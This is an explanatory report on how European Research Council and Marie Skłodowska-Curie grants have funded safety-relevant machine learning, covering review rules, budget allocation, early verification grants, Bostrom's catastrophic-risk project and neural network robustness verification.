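# European Research Council and Marie Skłodowska-Curie grants for safety-relevant machine learning

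## How the two schemes choose what to fund

The European Research Council (ERC) and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA) are European Union schemes that fund scientific research. The ERC began in 2007 and gives large grants to individual scientists, who use them to run a team for several years. The MSCA began in 1996 and pay for researchers to train and to move between countries. Both belong to Horizon Europe, the EU's €95.5 billion research programme for 2021 to 2027. The ERC's share is €16 billion and the MSCA's is €6.6 billion, according to Arfi's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026*, a set of slides from the EU agency that runs the fellowships.

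Neither scheme reserves money for artificial intelligence or for making it safe. Some of their money has gone to such work because scientists asked for it and reviewers liked the proposals. These projects concern machine learning, in which programs learn how to behave from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Which projects win money depends on who may apply, who judges the applications and how the funders divide their budgets.

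Both schemes are investigator-led, or "bottom-up" in EU language, meaning that researchers choose the question, reviewers judge the proposal, and the funder sets no topic. In the European Research Council's *Information for Applicants to the Starting and Consolidator Grant Calls* (2026), the heading on research fields is "no predetermined priorities". Horizon Europe also has directed calls, in which the funder states the topic and the results it expects, and groups of organisations explain how they would deliver them. If the European Commission published a directed call on detecting deception by language models, for example, somebody would probably be working on it a couple of years later. Investigator-led funding does not guarantee this, because a subject goes unstudied if no good researcher proposes it, but it allows a scientist to win a grant for a question that no official had thought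 of.

Defenders of the ERC also dispute that scientists ignore practical problems when left to choose their own topics. Silicon Republic's *ERC maps out the 6,707 research projects it funded under Horizon 2020* quotes this argument, which was based on a classification of the ERC's projects from the EU's previous research programme. About 14% were relevant to climate policy and green solutions, and roughly 10% to the digital transition. These percentages show that researchers do pick practical subjects, but not whether they pick the ones that most need covering.

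### The five main ERC grants

The ERC's Scientific Council, the scientists who set its strategy, draws up a work programme each year with the rules and budgets for the coming calls. The table gives the terms in the *ERC Work Programme 2027*. A Principal Investigator is the scientist who proposes and leads a project.

| Grant | Who can apply | Ceiling | Duration | Call budget | Expected awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
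| Starting | Up to 10 years after the PhD | €1.5 million | Up to 5 years | €594 million | 373 |
| Consolidator | 5 to 15 years after the PhD | €2 million | Up to 5 years | €618 million | 296 |
| Advanced | Established research leaders | €2.5 million | Up to 5 years | €798 million | 311 |
| ERC Plus | Leaders in their field, at any career stage | €7 million | 4 to 7 years | €210 million | 30 |
| Synergy | Two to four Principal Investigators together | €10 million | Up to 6 years | €500 million | 48 |

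The average Starting Grant, calculated as budget divided by number of awards, is €1.59 million. This is above the ceiling because some awards include a top-up. Applicants for Starting, Consolidator and Advanced Grants can ask for as much as €1 million more if the work needs it, or €2 million if they are moving to Europe from elsewhere. The top-up can cover any type of eligible cost, and a machine learning group would most naturally spend it on computing.

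The ERC Plus Grant, now in its second year, is for projects that an ordinary grant could not support. With 30 awards across all of science, it will seldom matter much to any one field. The Starting, Consolidator and Advanced Grants make up 980 of the 1,058 expected awards and about three quarters of the money in the five calls, so most of what follows is about them.

Applicants can be of any nationality and, with some exceptions such as sanctions, can live anywhere when they apply. The host institution must be in the EU or an associated country, meaning a non-EU country with an agreement to take part in the programme. It need not be a university. The European Research Council welcomes applications from people in industrial laboratories, and companies employ many of the researchers in this field. The Principal Investigator must spend at least 50% of their working time on the project for a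 Starting Grant, 40% for a Consolidator Grant and 30% for an Advanced Grant.

The money formally goes to the host institution, but ERC grants are portable. The Principal Investigator can ask to transfer all or part of a grant to another institution, for example after changing jobs, under conditions in the grant agreement that may also cover equipment. The university named when a grant is first announced is therefore not always where the work ended up.

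### What happens to an ERC proposal

Starting, Consolidator and Advanced Grants have two rounds of review, Step 1 and Step 2. Applicants submit everything at the start, but reviewers read it in stages. Synergy Grants have three rounds and their own arrangements for reviewers.

An ERC applicant first picks a panel, a committee of outside scientists that ranks the proposals in one broad field. Of the 28 panels on the 2027 list, 11 cover the physical sciences and engineering, 9 the life sciences, and 8 the social sciences and humanities. None is for artificial intelligence alone. Most machine learning proposals go to PE6, the panel for computer science and informatics, which includes what the ERC calls "intelligent systems". A proposal to prove theorems about learning could go to PE1, which covers mathematics, statistics and the mathematical foundations of computer science. One on what it would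 mean for a machine to have values might suit SH5, which includes philosophy.

The applicant can also name a second panel and list up to three people who should not review the proposal. If the chosen panel lacks the expertise, its chair and the chair of a better-suited panel can agree to move the proposal. A panel can ask for reviews from members of other panels or from specialists working remotely.

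Excellence is the ERC's sole criterion. The panel looks first at how ground-breaking and ambitious the project is, and then at whether the Principal Investigator has the creativity and expertise to carry it out. At Step 1, the panel asks whether the project addresses important scientific questions, has ambitious aims, would advance the frontier of knowledge, and takes a convincing approach. It gives no separate marks for benefit to society. An applicant who wants to work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value, therefore has to persuade the panel that the problem is scientifically important. Saying that a solution would prevent harm may help make that case, but it earns no marks by itself.

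At Step 1 the panel members see only Part I of the scientific proposal, which may run to five pages, and the applicant's CV and track record, which may run to four. Part II, with up to seven pages on methods, work plan and risks, stays unread. Reviewers first write their assessments separately. Then the panel meets, and it may decide not to discuss proposals to which every reviewer gave a low score. Each proposal comes out with one of four results:

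- A invited: excellent, and high enough in the ranking to go on to Step 2.
- A not invited: excellent, but too low in the ranking.
- B: of high quality, but not good enough to go on.
- C: not of sufficient quality.

At most 44 proposals per panel go on to Step 2. Proposals scored B or C are rejected at Step 1, and the applicants may be barred from applying to later calls.

At Step 2 the reviewers read the whole proposal and also assess its methods, timetable and resources. The panel members, who meet in the ERC's offices, then interview the applicant by video link for about 30 minutes. The applicant gives a short presentation and then answers questions, some of which may concern the budget. The panel can recommend cuts to the budget, but it must recommend or reject the proposal as a whole.

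This time there are two possible scores, A and B, and a proposal scored B will not be funded. An A means that the proposal deserves funding but may not get it, because the ERC funds proposals in ranked order until the budget runs out. An ethics review follows, separate from the scientific one, and artificial intelligence is among the areas it covers. It concerns whether the project itself complies with ethical principles and the law, so projects get no credit for having safety as their subject. For a 2027 Starting Grant, the process takes about fourteen months from the deadline to a signed agreement.

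### Money follows demand

A panel can only fund as many good proposals as its budget allows, so it matters how the European Research Council divides a call's budget. It does so in proportion to demand. Suppose that applicants request *r* euros from one panel and *R* euros from all the panels together, and that the call has *B* euros to give. The panel's indicative budget *b* is then

*b* = *B* × *r* / *R*.

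Take an invented panel whose applicants ask for 8% of all the money requested in the €594 million Starting Grant call. The panel gets 8% of €594 million, which is about €47.5 million, or some 32 grants at the €1.5 million ceiling. (At the average of €1.59 million, it would be 30.)

The formula can also be written as *b*/*r* = *B*/*R*, where *b*/*r* is the fraction of requested money that one panel can grant and *B*/*R* is the corresponding fraction for the whole call. The fraction is therefore the same for every panel, however many people apply to each. The European Research Council says the rule is meant to make success rates comparable across panels.

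Suppose requests across the whole call total €6 billion. The invented panel's 8% is then €480 million, or 320 applicants asking for €1.5 million each. If a surge of interest in alignment brings the panel 40 more applicants, all with alignment proposals and all asking for the full €1.5 million, its requests rise to €540 million and the whole call's to €6.06 billion. The panel's share rises from 8% to 8.9%, and its budget from €47.5 million to €52.9 million. The extra €5.4 million would pay for three or four more grants, and it comes out of the budgets of the other 27 panels.

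Those extra grants are not reserved for alignment, however. The panel ranks all 360 proposals on one list. If it rates the alignment proposals as highly as the rest, about four of the forty will win, because the call can fund just under a tenth of what applicants request. If it ranks all forty at the bottom, the extra money will go to researchers in other subjects, such as databases or computer graphics.

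Unlike a panel's budget, its limit of 44 interviews does not grow with demand. With 28 panels, the ERC can interview at most 1,232 Starting Grant applicants for an expected 373 awards, or a little over three people per grant. The invented panel with 8% of the demand has money for about 30 grants but can still interview only 44 people. If it gives an A to enough of them, roughly two in three will get a grant. The other 276 of its 320 applicants will already have been rejected on the basis of nine pages each. For a field that sends its proposals to a crowded panel, most of the selection therefore happens at Step 1, before reviewers have seen the detailed methods. That could hurt an unfamiliar subject, whose applicants must use some of their five pages to explain the problem.

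### What the MSCA reward

Like the ERC, the MSCA let applicants choose their field "in a fully bottom-up manner", according to the European Commission's *Guide for Applicants* (2026). But the MSCA's purpose is to train researchers and further their careers, and the selection criteria follow from that.

Two kinds of MSCA grant matter most here. A Postdoctoral Fellowship pays one researcher with a PhD to work in another country, usually for one or two years. Under the mobility rule, the researcher must not have lived or worked in the host country for more than twelve months in the three years before the deadline. A Doctoral Network funds a group of organisations, which may include companies, to jointly train doctoral candidates. The 2026 calls have €399 million for fellowships and €593 million for networks, according to the European Commission's *MSCA announce €1.25 billion to support cutting-edge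 research*.

A fellowship is worth about €209,000 over two years, or about a seventh of a full ERC Starting Grant, before family allowances and an adjustment for the cost of living in the host country. By the rates that Arfi lists, the EU pays €8,710 a month, made up of €6,350 as a living allowance, €710 for mobility, €1,000 for research, training and networking, and €650 for management and indirect costs. The €1,000 has to cover conferences and courses as well as research expenses, so a fellow who needs to train large models will depend on the host's computers.

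Experts judge a fellowship proposal on three criteria, each with a score out of 5:

- Excellence, with a weight of 50%: the quality of the research aims and methods, but also the supervision, the training and the researcher's own experience.
- Impact, 30%: what the fellowship will do for the researcher's career, how the team will spread its results, and how much the project will contribute to science, society and the economy.
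- Implementation, 20%: the work plan, the risks and the quality of the host.

Under these weights, an applicant with a lower excellence score can rank higher overall. An applicant who scores 5.0 for excellence and 4.0 for both impact and implementation gets 0.5 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. A rival who scores 4.6 for excellence and 4.8 for both impact and implementation gets 4.7, or 94%, and ranks higher. An ERC panel could not reverse the order in this way because it does not score impact and implementation separately.

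The impact criterion can help or hurt a safety proposal. Applicants can argue that their research would make AI systems less dangerous, and reviewers can award points for that argument. But contribution to society is only one of three things the criterion covers, so a brilliant safety project with a vague plan for the fellow's career will lose marks that it would not lose at the ERC.

Since the 2026 calls, nearly all MSCA schemes have also required a proposal to score at least 3 out of 5 on every criterion, according to *Marie Kurier* (2026) from NKS MSC, the programme's German contact point. A November 2025 draft of the rules, the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025), adds an overall minimum of 70%. In practice, a proposal needs a far higher score to be funded, as only 9.2% of proposals for fellowships within Europe succeeded in the 2025 call. Doctoral Networks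 use the same 50/30/20 weights, according to Digital AI Finance's *MSCA DN / RAISE DN Evaluation Criteria Analysis*, a set of notes by a group of applicants.

The fellowship evaluation has a single stage and no interview. Three to five experts read the proposal, which can be up to ten pages plus annexes, and write separate reports before agreeing on a common one. Eight panels cover all the sciences. Most machine learning proposals go to "Information Science and Engineering", and some theoretical ones go to mathematics. As at the ERC, each panel's budget depends on demand, but here the funder measures demand by the number of eligible proposals rather than the amount of money requested. Many more fellowship proposals on alignment would therefore increase the engineering panel's budget, but, as at the ERC, the panel could spend the extra money on other topics.

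An MSCA fellow is also less free to change institutions than an ERC grant holder. The European Commission lets fellows transfer their fellowships only "in very exceptional situations".

### Which grants count as safety research

Neither scheme sets topics in advance, so deciding which grants bear on safety requires a rule. Many of the relevant scientists would describe their work as mathematics or software engineering rather than safety research. Five lines of research come up most often.

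Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a given set, so it can rule out failures that testing might miss. Robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly when its inputs change or someone tampers with them. A model without it can do well in the laboratory and fail in use. Interpretability covers methods for finding out why a model produces an output, which can help people catch a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Fairness research studies errors that affect some groups of people more than others, which a good average score can hide. Learning theory is the study of when a model that did well on its training data will also do well on new data, and therefore of how far to trust a test result.

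A grant is *direct* if safety is its stated aim, *adjacent* if it has another aim but its methods serve safety, and *incidental* otherwise. Three invented projects illustrate the categories. A team that sets out to stop language models from misleading their users has a direct grant. A mathematician wants to bound how much a neural network's output can change when its input changes slightly, because the problem is beautiful. That grant is adjacent, since engineers could use the bound to certify a system. A group that trains a network to find tumours, and along the way publishes a method for flagging doubtful scans, has an incidental grant.

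The test's obvious weakness is that it relies on what applicants wrote about their aims. Applicants write to win funding and can add a word like "trustworthy" to an abstract with no effort, while someone whose work matters a great deal for safety may never have used the term. The labels therefore describe a project's purpose and don't measure its value, so an adjacent grant can easily turn out more useful than a direct one.

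### The ERC's own count of its AI projects

The ERC has counted its projects on artificial intelligence, but not those on safety. According to its *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence*, it funded 1,048 AI projects between 2007 and 2022, about 7% of all its projects. Their total budget was about €2.01 billion, or €1.9 million per project. The ERC's web page misprints the total as "€ 2 010 billion", but ERA Portal Austria's *New report highlights ERC funding on AI research* (2024) gives it as more than €2 billion. The share of AI projects grew over the period. It has been above 10% every year since 2015 and came close to 15% in 2021.

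The €2 billion includes projects that use AI for something else, as well as research on AI itself. The ERC counted every project that develops AI, applies it or studies its effects. Of the 1,048 projects, 238 concern health and 219 the green transition. According to the European Research Council's *ERC report shows frontier AI research can help deliver EU rules* (2026), the health projects had a budget of €450 million. They use AI for such things as detecting diseases early, choosing treatments and developing drugs. This work is valuable, and medical AI has safety problems of its own, but a team that trains a model to read scans is mostly not studying how to make models safe.

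The ERC has also defined AI broadly. In *AI in science* (2023), a survey of 1,034 grant holders, its definition included statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of updating probabilities as data come in), and search and optimisation methods. Many scientists who use such tools would not say that they work on AI.

The share of projects counted as AI depends on the definition. Silicon Republic reported a sorting of 6,707 Horizon 2020 projects in which roughly 10% dealt with the digital transition and half of those, about 335 projects or 5% of the total, focused on AI. The count of 1,048 puts AI's share at more than 10% a year for most of the same period, probably because it includes projects that use AI without focusing on it.

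None of these figures counts safety work separately, and 1,048 is not a reliable upper limit for the number of safety-relevant projects. For example, a project that proves ordinary software is free of a certain kind of bug may not involve AI, so it could be missing from the list even if its proof techniques later work on neural networks.

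## 2007 to 2016: software verification and a grant on catastrophic risk

Two of the ERC's early grants went to computer scientists who wanted to prove properties of ordinary software. Both grants ended in April 2016, shortly before researchers began to make much progress on proofs about neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most of today's AI. Some of the ideas carried over to that later work. A third grant, from the 2014 call, went to a philosopher who wanted better rules for making decisions about technologies that might cause a catastrophe, such as machine intelligence.

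### Probabilistic model checking and VERIWARE

Marta Kwiatkowska, a computer scientist at Oxford, won an Advanced Grant in the 2009 call for her project VERIWARE. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the panel as PE6 and the EU contribution as €2,060,360. The University of Oxford's *VERIWARE* page gives the project dates as May 2010 to April 2016.

Its subject was the software inside everyday devices such as pacemakers, glucose monitors and drones. Radio messages get lost and sensors break, so nearly any such device can fail, and it is more useful to know how often it will. Probabilistic model checking is a way to calculate that. An engineer describes the system as a set of states, with a probability for each move between states. The engineer then writes the desired property in a formal logic, which gives it one exact meaning, and an algorithm computes the probability that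 the property holds.

Take an invented sensor that sends an alarm by radio, where each try gets through with probability 0.9. The model has two states, *waiting* and *delivered*. From *waiting*, the system moves to *delivered* with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1. The engineer wants the alarm to arrive within two tries with probability at least 0.99, which in the usual notation is

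P≥0.99 [ F≤2 *delivered* ],

where F≤2 means "at some point within two steps". Let *x*ₖ be the probability of delivery within *k* tries, so that *x*₀ = 0. The first try either succeeds or leaves the system in *waiting* with one try fewer, which gives

*x*ₖ = 0.9 + 0.1 × *x*ₖ₋₁.

So *x*₁ = 0.9 and *x*₂ = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the property just holds.

If each try also has a 1% chance of killing the sensor's battery, a try succeeds with probability 0.9, fails harmlessly with probability 0.09 and prevents any further tries with probability 0.01. If the sensor may try as often as it likes, the probability *x* of eventual delivery satisfies *x* = 0.9 + 0.09*x*, so *x* = 0.9/0.91, or about 0.989. No number of retries will reach 0.99, so the designer needs a better battery. A thousand trials of the real sensor could not settle whether the true rate was below 0.99, because chance alone would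 move the measured rate by about 0.003. Realistic models have an equation like this for every state, often millions of them, and engineers solve them with a program such as PRISM, the model checker that Kwiatkowska's team extended.

According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for VERIWARE, the team extended the method to devices that compete with one another, control something physical, or must adapt while they run. The team modelled competition as a game, and the algorithm searched for the strategy that does best against a worst-case opponent. For example, if an opponent can jam one of the sensor's two tries and cut that try's chance of success to 0.6, the probability of success that the designer can guarantee with a good battery falls from 0.99 to 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. The team used the resulting program, PRISM-games, on case studies from sensor networks, energy grids and autonomous systems.

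The main physical example was the pacemaker. Whether a pulse is safe depends on what the heart is doing at that moment, so a framework called HeartVerify checks the pacemaker software together with a model of the individual patient's heart. It can also choose the software's timing delays to save energy or improve the heart's output without breaking the safety requirements. For devices that adapt, the team updated and rechecked its models as the system changed, instead of starting again each time.

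The VERIWARE team used machine learning only as a tool to help build controllers for larger systems. Size is a persistent problem for model checking because even ten devices with ten states each have ten billion combined states. A learning algorithm can use simulated runs to identify the states that matter and skip most of the rest.

The proofs are about the model, so they depend on assumptions such as the 0.9 in the example, and more computing power cannot correct a wrong one. If the true figure is 0.85, the alarm gets through within two tries with probability 0.978, and the algorithm cannot detect the error. Neural networks add another difficulty. As Kwiatkowska pointed out in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (2025), PRISM and similar tools work only on models made of states, and nobody can usefully write out an image classifier as a list of states. Her group gets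 round this by giving the network one job inside a larger model. In one example, a network estimates which square of a car park a vehicle is in, and a probabilistic game describes the driving. This is recognisably the VERIWARE approach with a learned part added, though Kwiatkowska still names scaling up to complex networks as a major challenge.

Judged by its stated aims, VERIWARE is adjacent, because the devices it studied ran programs that people had written, and the benefit for learned systems came later. One could argue that it is direct, since its whole purpose was to make devices safe.

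### Henzinger's distances

Thomas Henzinger, a computer scientist at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), won an Advanced Grant in the next year's call. His project, QUAREM, ran from May 2011 to April 2016 with €2,326,101 in funding, according to the data sheet *Quantitative Reactive Modeling*. In each of these two calls, about one in seven applicants in the physical sciences and engineering won a grant, based on figures in the Max Planck Society's *ERC Advanced Grant*.

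Henzinger thought that verification relied too much on yes-or-no answers. Suppose a program should answer every request, and one version misses one request in a thousand while another misses half of them. Classical verification classifies both as incorrect, although any engineer would prefer the first. Henzinger argued in *Quantitative reactive modeling and verification* (2013) that even probabilistic verification usually gives a yes-or-no answer, because it checks whether a requirement holds with a given probability.

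His alternative was to measure the distance *d*(*S*, *r*) between a system *S* and a requirement *r*. In the classical setting this distance is 0 if the system meets the requirement and 1 if it does not. Henzinger allowed any real value, so the two versions above could have distances of 0.001 and 0.5. He also asked that distances obey the triangle inequality,

*d*(*S*, *r*) ≤ *d*(*S*, *S*′) + *d*(*S*′, *r*),

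where *S*′ might be the design from which programmers wrote the code *S*. If the design is within 0.01 of the requirement and the code is within 0.02 of the design, then the code is within 0.03 of the requirement. Engineers can therefore check a large system in stages and add up the errors.

QUAREM's definition of robustness is the part of the project most relevant to machine learning. Henzinger treated robustness as continuity, meaning that a small change in a system's input causes only a small change in its output. Researchers later sought much the same property in image classifiers, whose classifications can change when someone alters a few pixels.

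He also preferred worst cases to averages, arguing that assumptions about how likely a program's inputs are can be very hard to justify. This is a fair objection to the 0.9 in the radio example, and it is stronger when an attacker picks the inputs. But the worst case for a radio link is that every message gets lost, which doesn't help a designer. Distances also have a weakness, because somebody has to choose them. One system may ignore very few requests but answer the rest slowly, while another answers faster but ignores more, and the choice of distance determines which one ranks higher.

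CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for QUAREM highlights three results. Henzinger's team found a way to calculate a system's average response time from a model before the system is built. It developed simplified models that safely overestimate quantities such as memory use, which engineers can refine until the estimate is close. It also wrote tools that make a program safe to run on several processors at once, choosing the fastest of the safe versions. None of these results concerns machine-learned systems, and the team was as interested in cell biology as in AI.

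QUAREM is also adjacent, mainly because of its work on robustness, though less closely than VERIWARE. The two projects shared some research. ISTA's *Quantitative Reactive Modeling* lists 117 publications, including a 2025 article on learning algorithms for verification that has Kwiatkowska as one of its nine authors. Both principal investigators later won further ERC grants.

### Nick Bostrom's grant on catastrophic threats

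The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including the risk of extinction. In 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of AI that far exceeds human abilities. In that year's ERC Advanced Grant call he won €2,066,976, according to the data sheet *Uncertainty and Precaution*, for the project "Uncertainty and Precaution: Environmental Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats" (UnPrEDICT).

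The project targeted the precautionary principle, which says roughly that people should guard against a serious threat without waiting for scientific certainty about it. The project's objective on CORDIS describes two problems with the principle. First, the research needed to resolve the uncertainty can itself be dangerous, as when scientists make a virus more infectious to study it. Second, the principle leaves out moral uncertainty, which often matters more than scientific uncertainty. Suppose a technology would do €1 trillion of damage in 200 years. Someone who discounts the future at 1% a year should pay up to €137 billion today to prevent it, while someone who discounts at 3% should pay at most €2.7 billion. Experiments can't settle which rate to use, because the choice is largely ethical.

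Bostrom planned to combine work on moral uncertainty with voting theory. One way to do this is to treat moral theories as voters and give more votes to the theories that the decision-maker finds more convincing. Simple majority rule works badly here because a theory with 60% of the votes would win every time, even when the options are almost equally good according to that theory and its choice would be disastrous according to the other.

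The project would then add several kinds of ignorance about facts. One is the "anthropic shadow". People can only look back on histories they survived, so a past without extinction-level disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Finally, the team would test its ideas on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), on biotechnology that can be used for harm as well as good, and on automation and machine intelligence.

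The project on "Environmental Decisions" had replaced geoengineering, its most obviously environmental case study, with information hazards by its report for April 2020 to March 2021 (CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 4*). An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information, such as a recipe for a deadlier virus. Investigator-led grants let scientists follow their interests in this way. The institute's earlier EU money, for a 2006 to 2008 project on human enhancement, had been more burdensome. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the staff produced the required "deliverables" while trying to protect time for the questions they cared about.

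CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution* page lists 14 publications from UnPrEDICT, four of which have AI in their titles. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) suggests that advanced AI might arrive as a collection of services instead of one all-powerful agent. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share any enormous profits. Bostrom wrote about whether AI developers should publish their work openly. He also wrote, with two co-authors, about what goals policy on superintelligent AI should have.

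Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), probably the best-known paper on the list, argues that there may be a level of technology at which civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless countries coordinate in the right way. In another paper, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall put an upper limit on the natural risk of human extinction. In its simplest form, their reasoning is that humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If nature had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping them out each year, their chance of lasting this long would be 0.9999 to the power of 200,000, or about 2 in a billion. The natural risk is therefore probably much lower, although the argument is complicated by the anthropic shadow, a selection effect that arises because only survivors can make the argument.

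None of the 14 titles mentions the main thing Bostrom had promised, a general replacement for the precautionary principle. The 2020–21 report describes such a framework as still to come, but it describes a mid-2020 workshop the same way, so parts of it were probably out of date. It is also hard to tell what the ERC's money added, because Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder, gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Some of these papers might have appeared without the ERC.

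UnPrEDICT counts as direct because its objective included guidance on machine intelligence as a possible source of catastrophe. That guidance was for people making decisions about AI, however, and either of the adjacent grants would have been more useful to an engineer checking a neural network.

### The end of the institute

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The freeze began while UnPrEDICT was still running, but the institute closed three years after the period covered by that 2020–21 report.

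Sandberg blames the closure on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, also found people who blamed the institute. A former member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and a senior researcher who resigned in 2021 told Bostrom that he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough, and the university sent him only a general statement. In these accounts, neither side gives the ERC grant as a reason for the closure.

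### What the award shows about the panels

The Bostrom grant is weak evidence that the ERC's humanities panels were open to research on AI risk, because the panel that chose it was SH3, "Environment, Space and Population" (European Research Council, *ERC Advanced Grants 2014 results*, 2015). SH3 covered sustainability science, demography, geography and planning, according to the European Research Council's *Draft ERC Work Programme 2014*. Its other two winners that year proposed to study the movement of pedestrians and cyclists, and family life in an era of divorce and remarriage.

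SH5, the panel that covered philosophy, made seven awards in the same call, two of them to philosophers: Nancy Cartwright, for work on how social science can improve policy, and Seumas Miller, for work on terrorism and collective responsibility. So it funded philosophy with practical aims, but how it would have judged Bostrom's proposal is unknown. The word "Environmental" in the proposal's title suited SH3. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) gives the proposal's title with "Ethical Decisions" instead.

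The award shows that a panel of social scientists could take speculative risks from machine intelligence seriously enough to fund research on them in a competitive year. In the social sciences and humanities, 34 of 525 proposals succeeded, or 6.5%, according to Research Professional News' *8 per cent success rate for ERC advanced grants* (2015).

Bostrom's grant is weak evidence about how such proposals usually fare. If his was the only one of its kind, a win would be twice as likely if panels gave this sort of work the ordinary 6.5% chance as if they gave it half that, so the result favours the higher rate by only two to one. If ten similar proposals failed, the evidence for the higher rate is even weaker. Bostrom was also an unusual applicant. He had written a bestseller and run his own institute for a decade, and a younger philosopher with the same idea might have done much worse.

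## 2017 to 2023: proving that neural networks are robust

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a neural network get it wrong. The change may be too small for a person to notice, and the network often assigns high confidence to the wrong answer. In *When to trust AI*, Kwiatkowska (2023) shows a photo of a red traffic light that a network classified as green after one pixel changed. In work from 2018, her group's attack reduced a traffic-light network's accuracy from 95% to 0%. The attack needed an average of three changed pixels and 0.304 seconds per image.

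These attacks gave verification researchers a new property to prove, namely that a network's answer stays the same when the picture barely changes. This property is easy to state exactly. Nobody can write an exact formula for "this picture contains a red light", so nobody can prove that a network recognises red lights.

That property is local robustness. Let *f*(*x*) be the class that the network assigns to an input *x*, and let η be a region around *x*. The network is locally robust at *x* if

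*f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every *y* in η.

The region is usually a small box containing every input that differs from *x* by at most ε in each of its numbers. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, the box contains 3 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with 1,466 digits. A proof can cover all of these images, which are too many to test individually.

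Local robustness is a weaker property than it may sound. It concerns one input at a time, so a proof for one photo does not apply to another. It also does not require the answer to be right, so a network that labels every picture "green" is locally robust at every input.

Researchers also measure the maximum safe radius at *x*, which is the distance to the nearest input that the network puts in a different class. A successful attack at distance 0.03 shows that the radius is at most 0.03. If a verifier rules out every adversarial example closer than 0.02, the radius is at least 0.02.

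### How verifiers work

Most networks that verifiers can handle alternate between two operations. First they multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add up the results. Then each neuron applies a function such as ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Fixing whether each neuron's input is positive or negative reduces the network to one linear formula, which is easy to check. A complete verifier therefore works through every combination of positive and negative that it cannot rule out. With 30 undecided neurons, there are 2^30 combinations, or more than a billion. Guy Katz and colleagues, who published an early complete verifier called Reluplex in 2017, proved that the problem is NP-complete (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). As far as anyone knows, the hardest cases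 therefore take exponential time.

An incomplete verifier skips the search and calculates limits on the output. If the limits are tight enough, they prove the property. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown", which can happen even when the property is true, but it never accepts a false property.

The simplest limits are intervals. For example, a very small network takes inputs *a* and *b* and outputs ReLU(2*a* − *b*), and a machine brakes when the output is above 1. The sensors read *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, but each reading may be off by up to 0.1.

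- *a* lies in [0.9, 1.1], so 2*a* lies in [1.8, 2.2].
- *b* lies in [0.4, 0.6], so 2*a* − *b* is at least 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and at most 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8.
- Both limits are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone.

The output lies in [1.2, 1.8] and never crosses 1. The machine brakes for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the box.

However, intervals can be much too wide, because they don't record where a number came from. If a later layer computed *a* − *a*, the answer would be 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and gives [0.9 − 1.1, 1.1 − 0.9], or [−0.2, 0.2]. Milder versions of this problem occur constantly in real networks, because the neurons in a layer share their inputs.

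*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) works through a small network in which the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one. Intervals show only that the wrong class scores at most 0.6 above the right one, so they cannot prove that the network is robust, although it is. The errors also accumulate across layers, and the paper reports that most linear and convolutional layers make the intervals 10 to 100 times wider. Even if every layer made them only 10 times wider and every ReLU then halved their width, six layers would make them 15,625 times wider.

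Better verifiers replace the two fixed numbers with linear formulas in the original inputs, so that *a* − *a* cancels to 0. CROWN is the best known of these. Because ReLU is not linear, CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If a neuron's input *x* lies between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75 × (*x* + 1), which is exact at both ends but gives 0.75 at *x* = 0, where the true value is 0.

When such gaps prevent a proof, the verifier can split the problem into one case with *x* < 0 and another with *x* ≥ 0. ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the gap disappears. This technique, called branch and bound, turns an incomplete method into a complete one, but every split can double the number of cases. The program α,β-CROWN makes this practical by computing bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

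### Six grants

Between the 2018 and 2023 calls, at least six ERC winners proposed work in this area or close to it.

| Project | Principal Investigator | Grant and call | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUN2MODEL | Marta Kwiatkowska, Oxford | Advanced, 2018 | Guarantees for networks and for agents that use them |
| RADDICS | Andreas Krause, ETH Zurich | Consolidator, 2018 | Learning to control machines without accidents |
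| VAMOS | Thomas Henzinger, ISTA | Advanced, 2020 | Monitoring software while it runs |
| SAFEAI | Martin Vechev, ETH Zurich | Consolidator, 2021 | Certifying networks and training them to be certifiable |
| DEUCE | Nils Jansen, Bochum | Starting, 2022 | Verification for agents that learn by trial and error |
| VeriDeL | Guy Katz, Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Starting, 2023 | Verifying larger networks |

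VAMOS is adjacent because it covers all kinds of software, while the other five grants are direct. This is a clear change from before 2017, when the same research community mostly proved properties of programs that people had written.

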